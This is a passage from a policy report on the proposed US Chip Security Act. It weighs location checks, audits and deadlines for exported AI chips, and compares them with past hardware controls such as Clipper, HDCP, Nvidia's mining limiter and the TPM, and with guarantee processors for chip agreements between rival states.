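2. Regular statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for.
3. Location checks by timing messages to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
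4. Any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that in Commerce's judgement shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

The "attestations" in the draft's second option are declarations by a company and involve no cryptography. This option would suit Microsoft or Amazon, which run their own data centres abroad. Commerce must first find that the American company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The draft does not clearly apply that condition to the other organisations that Commerce may approve, so a local partner in Malaysia could face a lower standard than Microsoft unless the final rule extended the condition to such partners.

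Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that the draft should require inspections at random or on very short notice instead of "periodic" ones, because an operator who knew the date could borrow chips for the day. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege something similar, and the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* says the defendants used hair dryers to move labels between servers. The criticism is right, but Commerce could fix this in its rule, since "periodic" inspections can still be unannounced. The draft also separately lets Commerce verify a chip's ownership and location in any way it thinks appropriate.

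A good audit need not take long. A company with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. If an auditor took ten minutes to switch on each server and check its chips' signed identities, inspecting them all would take one person about 2,080 hours, or a year of work. Checking 100 servers at random would take about two days and, as with altered servers, would almost certainly expose the company if 5% of its servers were dummies.

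The auditor would have to choose the servers from BIS's own records, because an operator could leave the dummies off its list. The audit therefore needs the register that the draft makes optional. It also needs chips that can prove their identity, even though the draft presents audits as an alternative to controls in the chip.

Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company in Germany but demand timing checks and surprise audits from a new reseller in Malaysia. That would put the effort where smuggling is most likely. But companies would have reason to lobby for the easiest category, and smugglers would have reason to form shell companies that qualified for it.

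### Deadlines and hardware lead times

If the June draft became law on 31 December 2026, its deadlines would fall on these dates:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes a proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism | One year | 31 December 2027 |
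| Commerce finishes its first study of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms identified in that study | Two years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

In the first year, Commerce would have only 95 days between the proposed rule and the final one. If it took comments for two months, as it is doing with its November rule on remote access, it would have about five weeks to read them and revise the rule. The final rule and the requirement are due on the same day, so companies could have no time to prepare after seeing the final version. Nvidia could probably cope, because it already has location software. A small server maker that had planned for audits might find in December that Commerce wanted timing checks.

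Rehman considers the deadlines far too long and wants Commerce to finish well before them. Delay does matter, because the total computing power of Nvidia's chips would more than double during the first year at the rate Petrie cites. But the year would be worthwhile if Commerce used it to test location checks on thousands of chips. The draft requires Commerce to consult widely but not to run a trial.

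The later deadlines fit poorly with the time needed to develop hardware. CNAS estimated that hardening a chip against physical attack would take 18 months to four years. If Nvidia waited for the 2028 study before starting, it would have at most two years before the latest date for a requirement, which is enough only for the faster part of that range. It could start now, but it would be designing for a requirement that Commerce might never impose. If the new chips reached the market at the end of 2030 and took four years to replace most of the old ones, the replacement would be largely complete at the end of 2034.

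Commerce would repeat the study each year for three more years, so it could add requirements as late as 2033. This would let the rule keep up with new attacks, but it would also give designers a reason to delay, since the next year's study might recommend something different. Designers have to finalize their circuits years before a chip ships, so an early statement of what 2030 chips must withstand would serve them better.

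The order of the studies is a bigger weakness. Only the second study must estimate how much it would cost to defeat each mechanism on a large scale, which would best show whether a control is worth having. Commerce could therefore bring a location check into force at the end of 2027 and learn a year later that smugglers could cheaply defeat it. The May 2025 version asked for the same estimate within one year. The June draft would still allow Commerce to include it in the first study.

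### What supporters and companies want

Support in Congress grew with each smuggling scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting AI chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). The final push followed Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate in early December. Lawmakers questioned Huang about a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that US prosecutors are investigating and that denies wrongdoing. These events strengthened the case for acting against smuggling but provided no new evidence that location checks work.

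Some supporters describe a stricter law than the June draft. *Action Alert* (2026), from the advocacy group FDD Action, told House members in March that the Act would make advanced chip manufacturers adopt technical security measures. Under the June draft, a manual audit might be enough, and a company that only manufactures chips would not have to adopt any measures.

Nvidia's position is harder to establish. The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly doubts that tracking is feasible, but Nvidia's representatives reportedly told Bill Foster in private that it is. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in a November interview that the representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and has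 an interest in saying so.

Both statements could be true. Nvidia's engineers may be confident that a GPU can answer a landmark server, while the Association worries about millions of chips in data centres with unreliable connections and owners who cheat. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Nvidia now requires of some foreign customers, supports Foster on the first point but does little to settle the Association's concerns. The episode also shows how Congress gets technical advice, since a legislator had to rely on private conversations with a company to judge whether that company could meet a requirement.

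The Business Times reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that removed another export measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defence bill. Its incentives on the Chip Security Act are mixed. A tracking rule would add costs and legal risk, and might put off customers who dislike being watched. But if Congress is worried enough about smuggling to consider banning sales to whole regions, a location check could cost Nvidia less than a ban. Companies that sell tracking technology stand to gain from the third and fourth options, which would create a market for their products.

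China objects to the whole package. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its criticism in July, when Congress moved to add the three chip bills to the defence bill.

### Easier licences for chips with controls

Congress could also reward companies for adding controls by loosening the export rules for their chips, as CNAS and rebuilding.tech proposed. The idea has been in the Chip Security Act since its first version in May 2025, which included the hope that better security would allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more countries. In the June draft, Commerce must tell Congress whether it recommends more flexible rules for chips that have a mechanism. It does not have to recommend any, or to act on its recommendations.

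A firm promise would be worth more. Suppose a Thai cloud company needs a licence for 2,000 accelerators under the rule that BIS issued in November. BIS could promise a decision within 30 days if all the company's existing chips passed their location checks, and put other applications in the ordinary queue. The company would have a reason to keep its firewall open and its records accurate. BIS would also keep some influence after the sale, because a company that stopped the checks would wait longer for its next order. The promise would not influence a buyer that planned only one purchase, perhaps because it was a front for smugglers, so BIS would still have to investigate first-time buyers in the usual way.

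The most valuable reward for Nvidia would be access to China, but Congress is moving to restrict it. The AI Overwatch Act, also in the defence bill, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. During that time, security features could not earn a designer the right to sell such chips there. The bargain would have to offer access to markets such as Thailand, Malaysia and Brazil, which are worth less to Nvidia but are also where chips most often go missing.

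A location check would not justify every kind of flexibility, because a Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without moving a chip. The June draft partly accounts for this, since its first study must look for ways to detect whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip as well as diverted it, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Reuters reports that the defence bill would separately make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. To license remote access, BIS would need to know who the cloud company's customers are, which a location check cannot show.

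### Whether BIS could enforce it

The June draft gives Commerce a lot of work but no money or staff to do it. In the first five years, Commerce would have to write a rule, publish five reports on security mechanisms and assess foreign competition every year. BIS might also have to run a register, review failed checks and arrange audits abroad. In early 2025, BIS had about a dozen export control officers overseas, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Investigating one company's cheating in Malaysia could take up much of that officer's year.

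Congress knows about the shortage, and in April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to station more of these officers abroad (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). More officers would help with audits, but BIS would also need people who can read a firmware review or tell a long internet route from a smuggled chip. Few such people work in government, and Nvidia can pay them far more. BIS could borrow some from NIST or the national laboratories. The June draft requires consultation with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the Energy Department runs several laboratories with the right skills.

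Without its own experts, BIS would depend on Nvidia for most of its evidence and for explanations of any anomaly. Nvidia could then influence the result without lying, for example by setting the threshold for a failed check a little high or by treating a group of chips that don't reply as a network fault. The June draft allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before anyone has to report a failure. If Nvidia persuaded BIS that 60 days was reasonable, smugglers would have two months to move the chips. BIS should at least receive the raw reply times and pay someone independent to recheck a sample of them.

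Under the June draft, breaking the rule counts as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most US export controls. The maximum civil fine under that law is about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. If 100 of the Malaysian company's chips disappeared, at $30,000 each, the transaction would be worth $3 million and the maximum civil fine would be $6million. A fine that size would hurt a small distributor but not Nvidia, though losing the right to export would hurt both.

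Finding the right company to fine would be harder. Nvidia could show that its firmware worked, Supermicro could show that it shipped the servers to the approved address, and the distributor could show that the buyer had passed a background check. The Malaysian company might be the only one to have broken a promise, and BIS has little power over a foreign company beyond cutting off its supply. In the TSMC and Huawei case, no settlement appears to have followed even though investigators knew who had made the chips. Commerce could avoid much of this with a rule that makes one company responsible for each chip until another formally accepts that responsibility. The June draft would allow such a rule, since it leaves the matter open.

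Commerce could also waive the requirements if it concluded that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and went against national security interests, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rule. It would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. These conditions are demanding, but Congress would have no vote. The figures on lost sales would probably come from Nvidia and AMD, the companies asking for the waiver. Commerce could cite Huawei's growing output as grounds, even if buyers had chosen Huawei's chips for reasons other than the tracking rule.

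Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. The June draft applies two sections of the 2018 law that keep much export information confidential and exempt export decisions from most of the usual rules on court review. Confidentiality protects honest companies from their competitors, but it would also make it hard for a researcher or a foreign government to find out how many checks had failed, unless Commerce chose to publish totals.

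### What other governments require

Other governments mostly regulate chip sales or AI models, not the design of the chip. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to a list of organisations to which Taiwanese companies may not export sensitive technology without a permit. The restriction applies directly to TSMC and gives Taiwan's government a way to punish a foundry that BIS would find hard to reach, but it does not require TSMC to put anything in its chips. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone exporting or trans-shipping advanced American AI chips. If Malaysian customs officers find an undeclared shipment, they can now stop it on their own authority.

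The EU controls exports of sensitive technology through a common list of controlled items and licences issued by its member states. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of large models. Neither the export rules nor the Act appears to require a chip to report its location or record how much computation it does.

An American rule would therefore reach data centres in all these places before their own governments had decided whether they wanted it. The June draft would require Commerce to explain how the rule would work in countries that restrict data exports or protect data privacy. Checking only a chip's location should cause few problems, but a European regulator could reasonably object if an American company had to give BIS everything that Fleet Intelligence collects.

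Malaysia's cooperation would make the American rule much easier to enforce. Malaysian inspectors could visit a Malaysian data centre at an hour's notice, while BIS officers usually need the host government's consent. Malaysia could also fine the operator, the one party in the example that American law can barely reach. In return, Malaysia might ask to see the results of checks on its territory. The June draft neither guarantees nor prohibits sharing them.

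## Earlier hardware controls that depended on several industries

Controls on AI accelerators are too new to show how well they would last, but controls on other chips have a longer record. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let police listen with legal authority. HDCP encrypts video between a player and a screen to prevent copying. Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards in 2021. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) protects cryptographic keys in most modern PCs. Clipper, HDCP and the TPM needed other companies to adopt them, whereas Nvidia could impose its limit alone.

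### Clipper: a secret design with two key holders

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative chip. Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government persuaded AT&T to switch to the new chip and promised to buy many of the devices.

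The Justice Department sponsored the key escrow system. VLSI Technology manufactured the first chips, and Mykotronx programmed them. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes how the system worked. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

1. In a secure building, a workstation generated a secret key for each chip and wrote it into the chip.
2. The workstation also split the key into two parts, neither of which was any use alone. NIST kept one part and the Treasury kept the other.
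3. At the start of a call, the chip sent an "access field" with its serial number and the key to that call, locked with the chip's own key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call without a valid field.
4. Police with authority for a wiretap took the serial number to both agencies, which supplied their parts of the key.

Officers from both agencies watched the chips being programmed but could not program them, and the people who programmed them could not decrypt calls. NIST acknowledged in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that this separation relied on procedures and that the chip's designers had not built in two-party control.

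The NSA kept the encryption method, Skipjack, secret so that nobody could make a compatible phone without the access field. Five outside experts with security clearances studied Skipjack and found no serious weakness, though they had little time. The NSA also lent Blaze a data card with the same access feature and agreed that he could publish what he found. Using only the card's normal functions, he found that the check on the access field was too weak. By trial and error, a user could find a false field that the other chip would accept, which would leave the police unable to decrypt anything.

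Blaze estimated that this took 28 minutes, and Denning and Smid put it at about 42. NIST replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the method was too slow for phone calls and did not expose users' conversations to eavesdroppers. It added, correctly, that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably use a different encryption product, which was also one of the main objections to Clipper.

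Few people outside government wanted the Clipper chip. Nearly all of the 298 comments NIST received from companies and individuals opposed it, though a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had collected 225 of them. The government approved Clipper anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard for federal agencies. AT&T was the only company to release a full product, and its phones cost more than $1,000 each. By early 1996 it had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 encrypting phones, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That total includes models without Clipper, one of them exportable, so buyers could get an encrypting phone from AT&T that the government had no special access to.

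NIST had expected the key-holding system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If all 15,000 phones had contained Clipper, the running costs would have been more than $1,000 a phone each year, though the system also held keys for government data cards.

The government had hoped to win companies over by making Clipper products easier to export than other strong encryption. By the end of the decade it had relaxed the export rules for other encryption products too, which removed the incentive. NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) cancelled the standard. The only organisation that commented on the standard supported withdrawing it.

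Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because companies could by then add encryption in software at almost no cost. The sales figures are consistent with that, but they don't show how many buyers disliked the price and how many distrusted the government.

### HDCP: hundreds of makers and one master key

Intel wrote the first HDCP specification, *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2000), with help from the chip company Silicon Image. An Intel subsidiary, Digital Content Protection, licenses the technology and issues the secret keys for every device. HDCP had more than 550 licensees by 2015, according to the *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2015) that Digital Content Protection and Warner Bros. filed against a seller of devices that allegedly removed HDCP.

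Warner Bros. and other studios demanded HDCP as a condition of showing their films, though no law required it. A television maker that left it out would have had unhappy customers. Device makers had little else to gain from HDCP, and Intel kept it cheap. It had to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, too few for the usual methods of encryption.

Intel's engineers therefore invented their own method. Each device had 40 secret numbers and a public identifier. When a player was connected to a television, each added up whichever of its own secret numbers the other's identifier selected. Both got the same total, which they used to encrypt the video. The totals matched because Digital Content Protection had calculated every device's numbers from a single master secret.

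In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that someone with the keys from about 40 suitable devices could calculate HDCP's master secret. A manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so the licensor in effect "sells a large portion of its master secret to every HDCP licensee". They advised the industry to abandon the design and estimated that a secure one would need fewer than 30,000 gates. Another researcher, Niels Ferguson, also found weaknesses but did not publish them because of US copyright law.

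Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) found no sign that the warning had changed Hollywood's plans. In September 2010 someone posted the master key on the internet, and Intel confirmed two days later that it was real, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Reports differed on whether someone had stolen the key or worked it out. Either way, anyone who had it could make valid keys for any device. Digital Content Protection could blacklist a compromised device's keys, but that did little to stop people who could create new ones.

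HDCP stayed in use after its master key leaked. According to TechSpot, an Intel spokesperson said that several hundred licensees would keep using it and that Intel could sue anyone who sold a device based on the leaked key. Schneier on Security's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* quotes a view that using the key required custom hardware, so black-market manufacturers were a bigger threat to Hollywood than hackers at home.

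Lawsuits had mixed results. One seller of devices that removed HDCP agreed to pay $5.2 million, according to Engadget's *4K copy protection removal shop settles for $5.2 million* (2016). LegendSky, the defendant in the Warner Bros. case, argued that its devices only weakened HDCP and that this was legal. It settled and withdrew some other products, but TechRaptor found the devices that had prompted the lawsuit still on sale.

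A later version, HDCP 2.0, uses standard encryption, as Crosby and colleagues had recommended. It also times messages to check that the player and the screen are in the same building, according to Digital Content Protection's *FAQs*. A landmark server would also time messages, but over hundreds of kilometres, to locate an AI chip.

Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) shows what it took to get so many manufacturers to agree. It requires products to follow the rules but not to pass any particular test, so manufacturers can check their own. Changes to the specification must not stop older products from working or add much to the cost, and manufacturers have 18 months to adopt them. Digital Content Protection can revoke a device's key if someone has copied or leaked the key, or if the NSA, a court or another authority orders the revocation. It can't revoke keys merely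 because a product line breaks the rules, and a manufacturer that objects to a revocation can go to arbitration.

An AI chip designer would want similar protection before letting an outside body disable its products. But these terms would be too weak for export control, because a badly designed chip could keep its valid identity.

### Nvidia's mining limiter: one company acting alone

In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying gaming cards faster than Nvidia could supply them. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep them from buying gaming cards.

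Nvidia needed no other company's agreement because it designed the chip, wrote the software that detected mining and held the signing keys. It said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another so that users could not remove the limit. Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia released a test driver containing internal code that switched the limit off on some machines. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and the copies still carried a valid signature.

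From May, Nvidia sold revised cards that this driver could not unlock and extended the limiter to more models. Developers of mining software recovered part of the lost speed that summer and all of it by May 2022. Hackers who broke into Nvidia in February 2022 demanded, among other things, that it remove the limiter. They leaked some of the company's old code-signing certificates, which criminals used to make malware look like Nvidia software. In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

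This is the closest of the four cases to a control on AI chips, since the same company tried to stop a GPU's owner from running one kind of program. The limiter checked for features of Ethereum's calculations, so miners could avoid it by changing their software or mining other currencies. A chip designed to recognise AI training would have the same problem. Developers could alter their programs to avoid a narrow test, and a broad one might slow down other work, such as weather forecasting.

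### The TPM: an open specification with a long wait

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores a computer's cryptographic keys and records which software ran when the computer started. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded an alliance to develop it in 1999, and the Trusted Computing Group took over the work in 2003. The Group publishes the specification, and companies such as Infineon and STMicroelectronics make the chips. Intel and AMD later built the same functions into their processors. The specification became an international standard in 2009, and a new version, TPM 2.0, followed in 2015.

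No organisation holds a master key for all TPMs. Each manufacturer certifies the identities of its own chips, and the computer's owner can usually turn the TPM off. In 2017, researchers found that Infineon's software produced weak keys. The flaw affected many laptops, including some with certified chips, but not other manufacturers' TPMs.

Adoption of TPMs was slow, and most people who bought a PC with one did so because they wanted Windows. In 2007 the US Defense Department began to require TPMs in new computers where they were available, and Microsoft started using them for disk encryption in Windows. Microsoft made TPM 2.0 compulsory on most new Windows 10 computers in 2016 and required it for Windows 11 in 2021, 22 years after the alliance began.

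Early critics of the TPM, including the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, warned that companies would use it to control what people did with their own computers. For years it mainly protected owners from thieves and malware. More recently, some game companies have required a TPM so they can recognise the computers of players banned for cheating. Operators who fear that a location check will lead to an off-switch have some reason to worry, because these companies found a way to use a part already in people's computers against them.

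### Who did what

| | Clipper | HDCP | Mining limiter | TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who specified it | The NSA; NIST published the standard | Intel, with Silicon Image | Nvidia | The Trusted Computing Group and its predecessor |
| Who built it | VLSI Technology and Mykotronx; AT&T made the phones | Hundreds of electronics companies | Nvidia, with Samsung as foundry | Several chip companies, later including Intel and AMD |
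| Who held the keys | NIST and the Treasury, half each | One Intel subsidiary | Nvidia | Each manufacturer certifies its chips; each chip keeps its own keys |
| Who tested it | Five cleared experts; then Blaze | Mostly the makers themselves; outside researchers | Nvidia; then miners | Makers, accredited laboratories and outside researchers |
| Who enforced its use | Nobody; export rules and government orders encouraged it | Film studios, through contracts and copyright suits | Nvidia, through drivers and firmware | Microsoft, through Windows; some government buyers |
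| What happened | Few sales; withdrawn in 2015 | Master key public in 2010; still in use | Fully bypassed in about 15 months | In most new PCs, despite flaws in some |

### Secrecy and outside review

Secrecy did not protect Clipper or HDCP. Blaze had no access to Clipper's classified documents. Crosby and colleagues did not know how Digital Content Protection generated its keys, but they proved that any method that fitted the published design would be insecure. Secrecy mainly kept out people who might have helped with Clipper and HDCP, although open designs also fail, as Infineon's customers discovered.

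Clipper's design would also have been hard to keep secret for long. NIST reported estimates that the chip could resist a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. The secret project in Petrie's threat model for AI chips has about $1 billion. A control on AI chips should therefore still work after an attacker has learned its whole design, as Petrie's licensing blocks are supposed to.

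Outside reviewers found the main flaws in Clipper and HDCP early. Blaze found Clipper's flaw about a year after the chip was announced, and Crosby and colleagues warned about HDCP nine years before its master key became public. But nobody had the power to make Intel change HDCP, and every television sold made a change more expensive. For an AI chip, outside reviewers would have to examine the design before the designer finalised the circuits, and BIS or another body would need the power to delay the chip if they found a serious flaw.

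### Who holds the keys

Clipper hardly tested its split keys, which look like the best protection against misuse and are similar to what Baker and colleagues recommend for any off-switch on AI chips. By September 1994, when Denning and Smid published their account, the two agencies had not released a single working key. The system never had to handle thousands of urgent requests or work with two key holders that distrusted each other.

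HDCP shows the danger of a single master secret, because each device contained information that helped an attacker calculate it. An H100 carries only the public half of Nvidia's firmware key, so taking apart any number of them would not reveal the private half. An attacker would have to steal the private half from Nvidia or trick the company into signing something. Nvidia can also sign the wrong thing by accident, as it did with the driver that disabled the mining limiter. Requiring a second signature from an independent reviewer might have prevented that, if the reviewer had tested the limiter before signing.

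### Whether buyers want the feature

Buyers accepted HDCP and the TPM because they came with things people wanted, such as films and Windows. The studios and Microsoft could withhold those things from anyone who refused the controls. Clipper's sponsors had no similar leverage over buyers, who could choose another phone or use encryption software.

Nvidia can also withhold warranty repairs, software updates and further chip orders from customers that don't accept location checks, and it already requires Fleet Intelligence for some foreign cloud companies. This gives a growing cloud company a strong reason to comply. A smuggler has much less reason to comply because, unlike a television owner who keeps wanting new films, the smuggler may never contact Nvidia again.

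Miners had a financial reason to defeat Nvidia's limiter and could share any method that worked. Owners of AI chips would have the same incentive to defeat a meter or licence that cut their computing power. A location check would barely affect an honest operator, so it should face less resistance.

### How AI chips differ

| | Number of makers | Price per unit | Likely attackers | Government backing |
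|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | One programmer of chips; one main phone maker | Over $1,000 for a phone | Criminals avoiding wiretaps | Strong, but use was voluntary |
| HDCP | Hundreds | Keys now cost 1.5 to 30 cents per device in bulk | Home copiers and black-market manufacturers | Copyright law |
| Mining limiter | One designer | $329 list price for the first card | Miners and software developers | None |
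| TPM | Several | Usually a few dollars | Thieves, malware writers and, lately, game cheats | Government purchasing |
| AI accelerators | A few designers; one dominant foundry | About $30,000 for an H100 | Smugglers, companies and perhaps states | Export law; a mandate is before Congress |

Given the price difference, designers of AI chips have no excuse for cryptography as weak as HDCP's. At four transistors a gate, the 30,000 gates that Crosby and colleagues wanted would take 120,000 transistors, or 0.00015% of those in an H100. Much better protection is therefore practical, although designers would still have to fit and test it.

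A high price also attracts better attackers. Few people would spend $1 million to copy films or mine faster on a $329 card, but an owner of 10,000 H100s has $300 million worth of chips to unlock. None of the four controls had to withstand a government determined to defeat it on thousands of devices. HDCP's survival after 2010 is therefore weak evidence that a control on AI chips could remain useful after a similar leak. The studios could tolerate some copying as long as most people kept paying, but a treaty might fail if one country secretly unlocked a single large cluster.

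Clipper's commercial failure is also a poor guide to how controls on AI chips would fare. Callers could use encryption software instead of the Clipper chip, but AI developers have no software substitute for an accelerator. A buyer who disliked Nvidia's control would need chips from another designer, and an American export rule would cover AMD and Google too. Huawei would be the main alternative, if it could make enough chips.

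Controls on AI chips will probably take less time to adopt than the TPM, which took 22 years. The Trusted Computing Group had to wait for many manufacturers and hundreds of millions of PC owners to adopt the TPM, and for most of that time no company or government required it. By contrast, a few designers supply nearly all AI accelerators, and the Chip Security Act would set deadlines. If Congress passes the act, the United States will have gone further than it did with Clipper, which it never made compulsory even for its own agencies.

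## Controls that rival governments could both trust

Nvidia's signature on an H100's firmware shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, which is enough for a bank worried about hackers. BIS can rely on the signature too, because it can question Nvidia, fine it or stop its exports. China can do little except refuse to buy. A Chinese inspector would worry about Nvidia itself, or about a secret order to it from Washington, and the signature would look the same whether or not those worries were justified. An American inspector would have the same problem with a report signed by Huawei.

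Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without telling the other. Each side's fears would depend on who made the chips and who runs them.

| Chips | Who checks | What the checker fears | What the owner fears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's, in Texas | China | Nvidia signs firmware that undercounts | Inspectors learn how the developer trains its models |
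| Huawei's, in Guizhou | United States | Huawei signs firmware that undercounts | Inspectors learn how the developer trains its models |
| Nvidia's, in Shanghai | United States | The operator tampers with the chips | The chips spy on their owner, or stop on an order from Washington |

The foundry is also suspect. China might think that Washington had pressured TSMC, and the United States would have similar doubts about SMIC. For export control, Nvidia can certify its chips, publish the approved fingerprints and run the verifier, but for a control that rival governments both trust, each side would have to do these jobs itself or watch the other do them.

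### The dispute over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits so it could sell the chip in China. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks". According to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, the regulator said unnamed American AI experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely as mature. It also pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Representatives Huizenga and Foster had introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act in May.

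The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported in mid-August that the authorities had since sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or security work.

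Nvidia denied the allegation at once and then published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a kill switch would help hackers, and compared a chip with one to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It distinguished kill switches from optional software that the customer controls. It also cited the Clipper chip as a warning, although the flaw that Blaze found in it did not expose users' calls.

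The regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence of a backdoor. China also had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Huawei, so the summons does not reliably show how worried its engineers were. But Nvidia had no good way to prove that its chips were free of backdoors. Handing over source code would not have ruled out that the chips ran different firmware or contained hidden circuits.

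Events since then have made Nvidia's position harder to defend in Beijing. Its representatives reportedly told Foster that tracking was feasible. That is part of what the regulator had alleged, but it doesn't show that Nvidia had hidden such a feature. Fleet Intelligence began as the kind of optional software that Nvidia had defended, but some foreign cloud companies now have to run it for American audits. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026, days before a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced its new limits on remote access to AI chips.

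### A guarantee processor inside a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, released in June 2025, proposes a way for rivals to check each other's chips without trusting the designer. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the paper. Its main idea is to leave the accelerator unchanged and put a much simpler chip between it and the outside world. This second chip, called a guarantee processor, would have an open design that anyone could study.

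For the agreement on 10²⁶ operations, the system would work roughly like this:

1. A manufacturer seals the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor inside one enclosure. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor.
2. When a developer connects thousands of these units, the guarantee processors check one another's identities and exchange encryption keys. This gives them a record of which accelerators are working together.
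3. During training, each guarantee processor measures the work of its own accelerator. The processors then combine their figures for the whole model.
4. They sign a statement that the total was below 10²⁶. The inspector does not see the exact total, the model or the data.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys, so the unit can no longer sign anything. The owners could also agree in advance that the circuit will destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing a large number of tiny fuses on it.

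The sensors and the erasing circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger them over a network. This partly answers the complaint about remote disabling.

Ansari points out two weaknesses. One guarded processor is easier to protect than thousands of small security blocks, but anyone who defeats it defeats the whole control. Also, nobody has published a measurement of how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic went through another chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic with other GPUs would take work equal to about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure, where it needs no encryption.

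### Who could change the rules

The guarantee processor could simply report, or it could also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them. The rules would be in its firmware, and the processor would accept a change only with the required signatures. These could range from the chip owner's alone to those of a group of states.

If *n* states take part and a change needs *k* signatures, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it. If five states took part and four had to sign, no state could impose a change alone, and any two could block one. If only China and the United States took part and both had to sign, each would have a veto.

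A state with a veto could stop everyone's accelerators as well as freeze the rules. The proposal would let the guarantee processor require a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, and stop the accelerator if none arrived. This would get security repairs onto every chip, but any state could block the next update by refusing to sign it. That state would suffer less than the others if it had a stock of ordinary chips. The states could reduce this risk by choosing a longer interval or by letting the old rules continue during a dispute. The proposal also discusses exempting some kinds of work from any later ban.

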